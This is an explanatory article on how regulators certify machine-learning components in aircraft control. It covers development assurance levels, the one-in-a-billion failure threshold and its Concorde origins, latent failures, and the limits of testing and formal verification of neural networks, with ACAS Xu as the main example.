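# Machine learning in safety-critical aircraft control: exhaustive testing, failure-probability thresholds and certification

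## How is the software that controls an aircraft approved?

In machine learning, developers fit a program's behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. Aircraft makers and their suppliers have proposed such learned components for jobs ranging from suggesting a radio frequency to finding the runway in a camera image. Before an airliner can include one, a government regulator must approve the design that contains it. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The approval process, known as certification, developed around conventional software, and its requirements are stricter for components that could do more harm.

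An autopilot function shows how the process works. Suppose the crew has set the autopilot to hold 10,000 feet and the aircraft has sunk slightly below that. The autopilot issues a pitch command to raise the nose by some amount. Pitch is the angle of the nose above or below the horizon.

### The control loop, and where learning could enter it

The pitch command is one step in a control loop. Sensors measure the aircraft's height and attitude, a computer calculates a command, and actuators move the control surfaces or change the engine thrust. The sensors then measure the result and the cycle starts again, many times a second. Holding an altitude takes two such loops, one inside the other. The outer loop, guidance, compares the measured height with 10,000 feet and works out a target pitch angle. The inner loop compares that target with the present pitch and moves the elevator, the hinged surface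 on the tail that tips the nose up or down. A textbook rule for the inner loop is

δ = K₁(θ_c − θ) − K₂q

where θ_c is the commanded pitch, θ the measured pitch, q the rate at which the nose is already rising, and δ the elevator deflection, positive when it raises the nose. Engineers choose the constants K₁ and K₂. Anyone who knows them can work out by hand what the elevator will do when the nose is two degrees too low. A neural network (a learned program built from layers of weighted sums) could calculate δ from the same three inputs, but through hundreds or thousands of weights that came out of a training run.

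A learned component could sit in four places around this loop. In inner-loop control, it would replace the formula, and its output would move the elevator almost at once. In guidance, it would choose the pitch target, and a conventional inner loop would follow that target, perhaps after limiting it to a safe range. In perception, it would supply a measurement, such as the aircraft's position relative to a runway, for conventional guidance to use. As an adviser, it would show the crew a suggestion, and nothing would move until a pilot acted. EASA works through examples of the last two in its concept paper on machine learning: a visual landing guidance system, studied with the company Daedalean, and the radio frequency suggestion. The paper's second issue came out in March 2024 (AIN, 2024).

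According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, the evidence a regulator wants depends on the software's role, and planning software poses a different problem from software that could directly influence control. But software that does not command the control surfaces directly can still be dangerous. In an automatic landing, a camera system that places the runway thirty metres too far to the left can do as much harm as a bad elevator command.

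The timing of the learning also matters. Developers can train a network on the ground and then fix its weights, which gives a frozen model. According to a glossary by The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, a frozen model may be deterministic on suitable hardware, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. In-service learning would keep changing the weights, and therefore the software, during operation, which fits badly with how regulators treat changes. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an applicant who modifies previously approved software first analyses what the change affects and what verification it requires. A network that adjusts itself in flight leaves no time for that analysis. The first certification efforts therefore concern frozen models, and the first version of ARP6983/ED-324, the standard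 that American and European industry bodies have been drafting for learned components, covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples, according to The Air Current.

A learned component also needs an operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. For the runway camera, an ODD might specify daylight, a minimum visibility, a range of approach angles and certain kinds of runway marking. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes operating conditions for conventional equipment more loosely, calling for it to function throughout the aeroplane's normal operating envelope and in the turbulence, lightning and rain that the aeroplane can reasonably be expected to meet. An ODD has to be more detailed because a network's accuracy depends on the contents of its training data. For example, a low sun or a freshly repainted runway may greatly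 affect a camera system without affecting an altimeter.

### From the safety rule to a development level

For large aeroplanes, approval of the pitch command starts from section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309), which the FAA revised in a final rule published on 27 August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The section applies to equipment and systems generally, whatever technology they use. It sets requirements for failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and the people aboard that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. Any catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. Hazardous conditions must be extremely remote, and major ones remote. According to a paraphrase by the training firm Sassofia (2024), the European counterpart, CS 25.1309, sets the same two requirements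 for catastrophic conditions.

To apply the rule, the applicant first identifies what can go wrong through a functional hazard assessment, which the FAA wants early in the design. Engineers ask what would happen if the aircraft lost each function or if the function went wrong. For the pitch command, they might classify losing the autopilot in cruise with a clear warning as a minor condition, because the pilots take over and their workload rises only a little. Losing it during a demanding approach may add significant work, which would make the condition major. If the autopilot pushes the nose hard down just before touchdown in an automatic landing, nobody has time to intervene, and people die. These classifications are illustrative, but the range of severity is realistic. The FAA warns that failure conditions of autoflight systems can be major, hazardous or catastrophic, even though regulations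 do not require aircraft to have these systems.

The crew's ability to notice a fault and act in time can lower the class, and bad weather or a critical phase of flight can raise it. Neither the class nor the aeroplane-level failure conditions depend on how engineers implement the function, so a neural network that computes the pitch command has the same failure conditions as the three-term formula. An applicant can make a learned component less critical by giving it a smaller job or adding other safeguards around it, but not by citing its average accuracy.

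The worst outcome on the list sets the function's development assurance level (DAL), which is how rigorously its developers have to work. The table matches the classes to the five levels, following Rapita Systems, which supplies verification tools to the industry. It also includes the FAA's definitions and the number of objectives that the software standard DO-178C sets for each level, as counted by the NASA engineer C. Michael Holloway in *Making the Implicit Explicit*.

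| Failure condition | Effect | Permitted likelihood | Level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possibly injuries | Remote | C | 63 |
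| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E | 0 |

Rapita Systems puts level C at 62 objectives instead of 63; the other counts agree.

Two standards from the engineering society SAE govern the steps between the hazard list and the individual parts. ARP4754B describes how to develop aircraft and their systems in a way that reveals mistakes. ARP4761A describes safety assessment methods, including fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing* explains that, under ARP4754B, the developer sets the level according to the severity of the failure conditions and then assigns levels to the hardware and software that implement the system. The Air Current gives the common abbreviations as FDAL for the level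 of a function and IDAL for the level of an item, meaning one piece of hardware or software. If a bad pitch command could be catastrophic and nothing else in the design would catch it, the program that calculates the command is a level A item.

### What DO-178C requires

RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C in December 2011 as part of a series that dates from 1982. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the same text as ED-12C. The standard consists mainly of objectives, with suggested activities for meeting them and descriptions of the evidence that shows they have been met. Only the objectives are binding. Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out in *Explicate ’78*, a study for the FAA that reconstructs the reasoning behind the standard, that developers may propose other activities, subject to the regulator's approval.

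In a hypothetical example, an autopilot must never command more than 15 degrees of nose-up pitch. System engineers pass this requirement to the software team, who restate it as a high-level software requirement. For software at the upper assurance levels, the team then breaks it into low-level requirements precise enough to code from. A programmer writes the code that limits the command to 15 degrees. The team records a link at every step, so a reviewer can start from the requirement and find the code, or start from a line of code and find the requirement behind it. This is called traceability, and it works only because people wrote both the requirements and the code.

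Reviewers check that each layer complies with the one above it and that the requirements are accurate and consistent. The tests are based on the requirements. One test might ask the finished program for 14 degrees and check that it commands 14, while another asks for 20 and checks that it commands 15. Robustness tests feed in abnormal inputs, such as a height reading that vanishes or jumps by a mile, and check that the program still behaves acceptably. Developers must also show that the program is compatible with the onboard computer that will run it.

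Holloway and Graydon show that the core requirements already apply at level D. The high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements and trace to them, and the finished program must satisfy the high-level requirements and cope robustly with abnormal conditions. The number of objectives more than doubles at level C, which adds separate verification of the low-level requirements, the software architecture and the source code. Level C also adds checks on the accuracy of the algorithms and a first measure of structural coverage, which records how much of the code the tests have exercised. Level B adds only about six objectives, but it also requires independence for many of the existing ones, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking. Rapita Systems counts 33 objectives that require independence at level A and five at level D.

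The step from level B to level A is smaller still, and Holloway and Graydon find that all of it concerns confidence. Developers of a level A program have to give better grounds for believing that it is correct, but the standard of correctness is no higher than at level B.

Correctness here means meeting the requirements. Holloway points out that DO-178C assumes, without stating it, that a program will not contribute to unsafe conditions if it meets sound requirements. The system safety process, which is outside the standard, determines whether the requirements are sound. If the 15-degree limit should have been 10, a team could satisfy all 71 objectives and still deliver a dangerous autopilot. The assumption is a bigger problem for learned components, because developers often use machine learning for tasks, such as recognising a runway, that they cannot specify completely in words.

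DO-254, also from RTCA, is the corresponding standard for complex electronic hardware. Both standards would apply to a network that runs on a custom chip.

### Who accepts the evidence

These industry standards are means of compliance, methods that a regulator accepts for showing that a design meets a rule. They are not themselves law. The FAA's circular AC 20-115D, issued in July 2017 and still listed as active, recognises DO-178C as one acceptable means, but not the only one. An applicant who chooses this means must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) also allows alternatives, provided that they meet the relevant requirements, give an equivalent level of software safety, and have the agency's approval for the particular product.

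Each agency writes or adopts the rules for its own territory, publishes the means of compliance that it accepts, and examines individual designs against them. The agencies keep the two software documents aligned as far as practicable. Neither the law nor DO-178C forbids a neural network in the pitch loop, but the applicant has to bring an argument that the regulator will accept, and few ready-made arguments are available. The technique supplements to DO-178C cover model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proof), but not machine learning. For machine learning, EASA offers its concept paper, which it may bring into a project through a Certification Review Item. The agency describes the paper's objectives as a first usable set and not yet as definitive guidance.

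### Random failures and development errors

Certification treats random hardware failures and development errors differently. Random hardware failures, such as a worn-out sensor, a cracked solder joint or a lost bit in a memory chip, affect one unit at a time. Engineers can estimate their rates from experience, and a second or third unit protects against them. A development error is a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation, and every copy contains it from delivery. If three flight computers run the same program and the program mishandles a certain combination of height and speed, all three will issue the same wrong pitch command at the same moment. The FAA therefore counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and it lists errors in requirements and design among the common causes to look for.

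Engineers used to find development errors by testing a system exhaustively, and the FAA still considers that suitable for simple systems. For complex systems, it accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Developers instead use development assurance, a planned and disciplined process that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected their mistakes. DO-178C applies development assurance to software.

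A frozen network's mistakes do not fit neatly into either category, part failure or development error. If the network misplaces a runway while its computer is working properly, no part has broken, and it will make the same mistake whenever it receives the same image, as it would with a development error. Yet its developers may be unable to identify a mistaken requirement or a faulty line of code. They usually know such mistakes only as a rate, the fraction of test images the network got wrong.

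An applicant with a learned component in a critical function must verify its behaviour thoroughly and meet a numerical limit on failure. Verification requires written requirements, a trace from every part of the program back to them, and tests that cover every important condition. For a catastrophic failure condition, the limit is on the order of one occurrence per billion flight hours. The FAA intends the numbers to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it, so the applicant must meet both demands.

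## What does the one-in-a-billion failure threshold require?

Section 25.1309, the rule for large aeroplanes, states its limits in words and requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". The FAA gives a number for that phrase in its circular AC 25.1309-1B of 30 August 2024, and EASA's counterpart, AMC 25.1309, uses the same scale. The last column of the table applies each upper limit to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that fly 60,000 hours each.

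| Failure condition | Permitted probability per flight hour | The limit in words | Occurrences in 60 million fleet hours at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ or less | May happen one or more times in the life of each aeroplane | 60,000 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ or less | Not expected on every aeroplane, but may happen several times across a number of them | 600 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ or less | May happen a few times in the life of the whole type | 6 |
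| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less | Not expected in the life of the whole type | 0.06 |

These figures are orders of magnitude, because data on component failures are rarely precise. The FAA may accept a calculated value up to twice the limit for a major condition and up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. It does not require a calculation for minor conditions.

The allowed probability of a hazardous condition is 100 times that of a catastrophic one, and a single death can determine which class applies, since the FAA counts two fatalities as "multiple". In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that revised section 25.1309, the FAA dropped a proposed note that would have capped the hazardous class at one fatal injury, after manufacturers objected that it was too restrictive. Manufacturers may continue to judge what counts as a small number of deaths partly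 by the size of the aeroplane.

The unit in the table is the average probability per flight hour. In principle, this is the number of times the condition will occur over the working life of every aeroplane of the type, divided by all the hours they will fly. In practice, the applicant defines an average flight, works out the probability of the condition on each of a series of such flights, and averages:

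P per hour = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / (N × T)

Here P₁ to P_N are the probabilities on successive flights, N is the number of flights and T is the average flight length in hours. The probabilities can differ from flight to flight because a hidden fault may persist until somebody checks for it.

For a failure condition that matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA has applicants divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is. Averaging over the whole flight would understate the risk. Suppose a runway camera has a 4 × 10⁻⁹ chance of causing a fatal landing at the end of a four-hour flight. Under the FAA's method the figure stays at 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is over the limit. Dividing by four would bring it down to the limit, although all the risk falls in the last few minutes.

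### Where the figure comes from

The number goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA's historical account, the British aviation authority in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It reasoned that systems on the new aeroplane should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of all the catastrophic failure conditions to check that total proved onerous, so the authority assumed that there were no more than a hundred and gave each an equal share:

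10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, in the first version of its circular.

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from a different accident rate, roughly four per million hours worldwide in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four in 10 million, so on this account the limit of one in 10 million was meant to improve on the record. The two accounts agree after that. The figure of a hundred conditions was chosen for convenience, and Sassofia's summary of the European guidance calls it arbitrary.

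The threshold is therefore one failure condition's share of a total allowed accident rate, which regulators derived from two rough estimates and a round number. If all hundred conditions were exactly at the limit, the hypothetical fleet would have six accidents. The FAA has kept its values because aircraft designed under them, with fail-safe principles, have had an acceptable service record, and it does not present them as accident-rate goals. It also warns that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

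Failure-probability calculations for new technology deserve particular suspicion. Boeing predicted that a battery on its 787 would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board later recommended that the FAA make sure applicants justify the assumptions and data behind their safety assessments of new technology, and the FAA added guidance on this to the 2024 circular. If a novel system lacks adequate data, the applicant should make the analysis or the design more conservative.

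### Single failures and hidden failures

No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however small its probability. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the FAA already told designers to assume that any single component could fail on any flight, regardless of how unlikely that was, and section 25.1309 now contains the ban itself. Even a valve that fails once in a trillion hours cannot be the only thing that keeps an aeroplane in the air. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, including one for failures that any knowledgeable and experienced person would agree will not happen. The applicant may not use probabilities to argue for that exception.

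A catastrophic condition therefore normally requires at least two independent failures. A fault tree puts the accident at the top and the individual failures at the bottom. An AND gate joins failures that must happen together, and their probabilities multiply. An OR gate joins failures that are each enough on their own, and their probabilities add when they are small.

Suppose two separate channels compute the autopilot's pitch command, each with its own sensors, computer and power supply, and the aeroplane is lost only if both fail on the same flight. Each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. In a one-hour flight, the probability of losing both is

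10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which is a tenth of the limit. Two channels that would each be just good enough for a major condition together satisfy the requirement for a catastrophic one.

This assumes that both channels are working at take-off. Suppose instead that the second channel is a standby, and nobody would notice its failure until a check every 100 hours. The chance that it has already failed then averages about 5 × 10⁻⁴ over the interval, and the probability of losing both channels rises to

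10⁻⁵ × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁹

or five times the limit. Engineers call such hidden failures latent.

Latent failures were a main target of the revision that took effect on 26 September 2024. According to the FAA, the earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aeroplane with a latent failure that could combine with one other failure to cause an accident. Applicants must now eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise keep them as brief as possible, unless the system would meet the safety limits with the latent failure present. Stricter requirements apply when two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The applicant must show that more fault tolerance is impractical. Once a latent failure has occurred, the remaining probability of catastrophe must be remote, about 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the latent failures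 that could combine with any one active failure may have a total probability of at most 1/1000. EASA adopted similar criteria in January 2020.

That 1/1000 limit is the only probability that section 25.1309 states as a number, and a design can violate it while meeting the one-in-a-billion threshold. The FAA gives an example of a fault tree with seven combinations of failures on a 2.5-hour flight. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within the limit for a catastrophic condition, but three of the seven combinations violate the limits on latent failures.

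### Why software has no failure rate

Now suppose that both channels of the pitch command run the same program, and that the program contains a mistake which appears only at one unusual combination of height and speed. If flights meet this combination once in 10 million hours, the mistake enters the fault tree through an OR gate:

10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The result is a hundred times the limit, and the second channel provides no benefit. The joint failure also counts as a single failure, so making the combination of height and speed rarer would not by itself make the design acceptable.

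In a real project, nobody would have the 10⁻⁷ figure, even though it looks like a failure rate for the software. A manufacturer who knew about the mistake would correct the program, and one who did not could not say how often flights would trigger it. Hardware failure rates have a firmer basis because a large population of similar parts fails at a nearly constant, measurable rate between early defects and eventual wear-out. A program does not wear out, and its copies are identical, so a thousand installed copies are still only one sample of the design. Measuring a rate this low by testing would take an impractical number of hours.

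Under the FAA's definitions, errors may cause failures but "are not considered to be failures", and the applicant deals with them through development assurance. Under DO-178C, developing a program to a given level does not give it a failure rate, and safety analysts may not use the level as they would use a hardware rate. Meeting Level A therefore does not establish a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. For the pitch command, the fault tree gives failure probabilities for the hardware, but the case for the shared program depends on how its developers specified, built and checked it.

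The FAA likewise does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew or maintenance error. Instead, it asks whether the crew would recognise a problem and could reasonably be expected to deal with it in time.

Some designers give the channels different programs, written by separate teams, to make a shared mistake less likely. This may strengthen the case for independence, but the teams could still work from the same faulty requirement.

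### Is a network's mistake a random failure?

Unlike developers of conventional software, developers of a learned component know its error rate, at least on their test data. If a network misplaces the runway on one approach in 10,000, the error could reasonably be classified either way, and the FAA's circular contains no guidance specific to machine learning.

The case for classifying a misread image as a development error starts from the FAA's definition of a failure, an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. No such occurrence takes place when the network misreads an image. On this view, the network receives a development assurance level but no failure rate, and two copies of it count as one. But development assurance is meant to remove errors, and here the developers know that some remain. They may be unable to remove one in isolation, because retraining can change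 the network's outputs for many other images.

On the opposing view, the random element is the world outside. Haze, sun angle and worn paint vary from one approach to the next, so difficult images arrive at random, and developers can measure how often. Regulators already accept statistical evidence for automatic landing systems, whose makers simulate many landings in varying winds to show how rarely the aeroplane would touch down in the wrong place. The network's 10⁻⁴ per approach could then enter the fault tree like a hardware rate. If an undetected mistake would be catastrophic, the design would need an independent safeguard that misses no more than one mistake in 100,000:

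10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per approach

Independence is hard to show for such a safeguard. Suppose it is a second network that is also wrong once in 10,000 approaches. If the two networks' errors were independent, both would be wrong together once in 100 million approaches. But both receive images taken through the same haze, and they may have learned from similar images. If the second network is wrong on one in ten of the approaches that the first gets wrong, they are wrong together once in 100,000, a thousand times more often. Developers cannot work out this overlap from the networks' separate test scores, so they have to measure it on the few images that the first network gets wrong.

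The measured rate also applies only to a particular mixture of conditions. A network that errs once in 10,000 approaches overall might err once in ten with a low sun behind haze. The FAA limits how far applicants may average over such conditions. An analysis should usually assign a probability of 1 to a condition the aeroplane is designed for, such as landing in very low visibility. The circular lists accepted probabilities for some other conditions (a recent Dutch study puts a tail wind above 10 knots during take-off or landing at 3 × 10⁻³ per flight), but none for glare or worn runway markings. An applicant could propose a value supported by statistically valid data, but would also have to show that the condition and the failure are independent or account for the link between them. With a camera, the two are clearly linked because glare causes the mistake.

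Classifying the mistake as a development error fits the FAA's definitions better and is also more cautious, because the applicant then gets no credit for adding copies of the same network. Still, an assessor who knows that a component is wrong once in 10,000 approaches cannot reasonably treat it like a program with no known errors. The applicant would probably have to show both that the development was sound and that the rest of the design can tolerate mistakes at the measured rate.

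In that case the 2024 limits on latent failures could also apply. Suppose a run-time monitor, a separate function that checks the network's output in flight, could fail without anyone noticing. If the regulator counted the network's mistakes as active failures, the applicant would have to assume the monitor had already failed and show that the network alone would cause a catastrophe no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours.

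### Smaller aircraft, air taxis and drones

The billionth is not universal. AC 23.1309-1E, the FAA's 2011 circular for small aeroplanes, repeats the reasoning behind the Concorde figure with different inputs. For aeroplanes of up to 6,000 pounds with a single piston engine, it starts from about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours, attributes a tenth of these to systems, and assumes ten catastrophic conditions instead of a hundred:

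10⁻⁴ × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

The limit is 10⁻⁷ for aeroplanes of the same weight with several piston engines or a turbine, 10⁻⁸ for heavier ones, and 10⁻⁹ for the commuter class. Development requirements are also less strict for the lighter classes, and in the two lightest, software that could cause a catastrophe needs to meet only level C. The FAA relaxed the requirements partly so that owners could afford equipment, such as better displays, that may prevent more accidents than its failures cause.

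For passenger-carrying aircraft that take off vertically, the failure limit depends more on use than on size. EASA first issued a special condition for these aircraft, SC-VTOL, in 2019. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the 10⁻⁹ limit applies to catastrophic failures in Category Enhanced, which covers aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas, while minor failures may occur at 10⁻³. A four-seat air taxi thus has the same limit as an airliner, although a conventional aeroplane of similar weight may be allowed a catastrophic failure probability 100 or 1,000 times higher. In Category Basic, the limit for an aircraft with at most one passenger is 10⁻⁷.

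A drone has nobody aboard, so the danger depends mainly on what is below it and what else is flying nearby. For medium-risk operations, European regulators use SORA, a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. It assesses the whole operation and assigns it one of six levels. The tolerated rate of losing control falls tenfold with each level, from about one loss in ten flight hours at the lowest to one in a million at the highest. The same drone with the same learned component can therefore face very different requirements over farmland and over a town.

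## Can a neural network be checked for every input?

Engineers have to estimate how often a program goes wrong because they cannot run it on every possible input and check every output. A 32-bit number can take 2³² values, about 4.3 billion, so a program with two such inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible cases. A computer that ran a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to get through them. The pitch rule from the autopilot example has three inputs, which raises the time to 2.5 trillion years. Five inputs give 2¹⁶⁰ cases, or roughly 10⁴⁸. A small colour photograph, 224 pixels on each side, consists of 150,528 brightness values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible photographs has more than 362,000 digits.

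Coarser inputs sometimes make exhaustive testing practical. If three sensors delivered only 12 bits each, the same computer could try every combination in about 69 seconds. But many control programs also use earlier readings, for instance to smooth out noise, and each one multiplies the number of cases. A program that uses the last ten readings from those three sensors has 2³⁶⁰ cases. Exhaustive testing is therefore impractical for most conventional flight software too. Neural networks are at a disadvantage because the usual substitutes for exhaustive testing do not work well on them.

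### How conventional software manages with few tests

The autopilot might enforce its 15-degree limit on nose-up pitch with a single line of code that reduces any larger command to 15. Testers who have tried 20 degrees do not need to try 21 or 30, because they can see from the code that it handles every value above 15 in the same way. A few tests can represent billions of inputs, as long as people can read the code and trace each line to a requirement.

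Under DO-178C, structural coverage checks the tests themselves. If a line of code never runs during testing, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may not belong in the program. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), where the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

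Suppose the autopilot sends its pitch command to the elevator only if the autopilot is engaged and at least one of two pitch sensors is valid. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Autopilot engaged | Sensor 1 valid | Sensor 2 valid | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
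| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the autopilot is engaged, and the outcome changes. The outcome also changes between tests 1 and 3, which differ only in the first sensor, and between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in the second. If the programmer had forgotten the second sensor, test 4 would fail. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so one with 20 conditions could need as few as 21 instead of about a million.

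The four tests would still miss some mistakes. If the programmer had written "exactly one sensor is valid" instead of "at least one", the program would pass all four tests but withhold the command whenever both sensors were working, as they nearly always are. A test of the requirement with both sensors working would reveal the error. MC/DC measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code's logic, but the requirements determine the correct outputs.

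### A single test can cover a whole network

A small network can compute the size of a pitch error, ignoring its sign. It needs two hidden nodes, each of which applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With e as the pitch error in degrees, the network computes

h₁ = max(0, e)

h₂ = max(0, −e)

output = h₁ + h₂

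The weights are 1 and −1 in the first layer and 1 and 1 in the second. The code that runs the network loops over the hidden nodes. For each node, it multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

A test with an error of 3 degrees gives the first node a sum of 3, which passes through unchanged, and the second node a sum of −3, which becomes zero. The output is 3, which is correct. This one test executes every statement and takes the code's only decision both ways. Because that decision has a single condition, the test also satisfies MC/DC.

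If training had left the last weight at 0.5 instead of 1, the same test would still produce 3, with the same full coverage, but an error of −4 degrees would produce 2. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, make the same point about larger networks in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They note that a single test can achieve 100% coverage because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The weights are data, so the same loop could run a network with ten million of them, and covering the code reveals almost nothing about them.

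Traceability fails for a related reason. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that people cannot interpret the weights of a deep network, which limits any direct link from a requirement to the implementation. Even the tiny network has this problem. If its first weight were 2 instead of 1, and the matching weight in the second layer were 0.5, every output would stay the same, so no requirement on the network's behaviour could be the reason the first weight is 1 rather than 2.

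A tester could instead count the network's on-off patterns. In the tiny network, a positive error switches on the first node and a negative error switches on the second, so two tests would cover both patterns. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Within any one pattern, though, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, so a tester can use mathematics to deal with all the inputs in that pattern at once.

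### Proving a property for a whole range of inputs

Formal verification uses this fact to replace tests with a proof. The engineer specifies a range of inputs and a condition that the output must satisfy. A program called a solver then looks for a counterexample, an input within the range whose output breaks the condition. If the solver can show that none exists, it has proved that the condition holds for every input in the range.

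Suppose the property is that the tiny network's output never exceeds 10 when the pitch error is between −10 and 10 degrees. Each of the two ReLUs can be on or off, so there are four cases. If only the first is on, the error is positive and the output equals the error, so it is at most 10. If only the second is on, the output is the error with its sign reversed, which is also at most 10. The ReLUs can both be on, or both be off, only when the error is zero, and then the output is zero. The property therefore holds for every error in the range.

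Each case is a linear programming problem, which standard algorithms solve efficiently, but the number of cases doubles with every ReLU. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) also showed that the problem is NP-complete, even for simple properties. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but every known method that is guaranteed to find one or rule one out may need work that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Real networks are often easier.

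Solvers can avoid many of the cases by bounding the output. The simplest way is to pass ranges through the network. In the example, each hidden node lies between 0 and 10, so their sum lies between 0 and 20. This range is too loose to prove a limit of 10 because it allows both nodes to be large at once, which cannot happen. The solver can split the input range at zero and compute the bounds again for each half. For negative errors, the first node is zero and the sum is at most 10, and the same holds for positive errors with the second node. This procedure, called branch and bound, needs to split only where the bounds are too loose.

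Better bounds need fewer splits. Over this range, a straight line lies above each ReLU:

h₁ ≤ (e + 10)/2

h₂ ≤ (10 − e)/2

When the solver adds the two, the error cancels and leaves exactly 10, so the solver has proved the property without examining any cases. The tool α,β-CROWN applies this idea to much larger networks. It computes linear bounds on graphics processors and closes the remaining gaps with branch and bound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first in the 2025 round of this annual competition between verification tools.

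### ACAS Xu, the standard example

The best-known networks in this field come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tells the aircraft either that it is clear of conflict or that it should turn left or right, weakly or strongly. Its designers computed these advisories in advance and stored them in a lookup table of about two gigabytes, which is large for avionics. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table, with one network for each combination of previous advisory and time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Each network has five inputs, which describe the geometry and speeds of the encounter, and about 13,000 parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, all 45 networks together take up less than three megabytes.

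Compressing the table into a neural network made verification harder. Engineers can inspect a table entry by entry, but a network only approximates the entries it was trained on and also produces outputs for all the points between them. Five 32-bit inputs give 2¹⁶⁰ possible cases.

At the time, dedicated tools could handle networks with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden nodes, while the ACAS Xu networks have 300 each. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming, to work with ReLUs directly. Their solver represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function while it searches for a solution. It corrects these mismatches one at a time and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when that fails. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) calls this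 lazy splitting and explains that it became possible once the solver had a built-in rule for ReLUs. Many ReLUs never needed splitting, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more.

Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when it is close and on a collision course. They also proved for certain inputs that small disturbances would not change the advice. Other properties turned out to be false. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was to turn weakly left, one network should have either repeated that advice or output "clear of conflict", but the solver found an input for which it did neither. Some proofs took seconds and others days, and a few attempts never finished.

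Newer tools have surpassed those results. The full set has ten properties, four of which apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Most of the failures involve one property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-ranked option when the intruder is distant and much slower. A network that violates it will order an unnecessary turn, which is a nuisance but not necessarily a danger.

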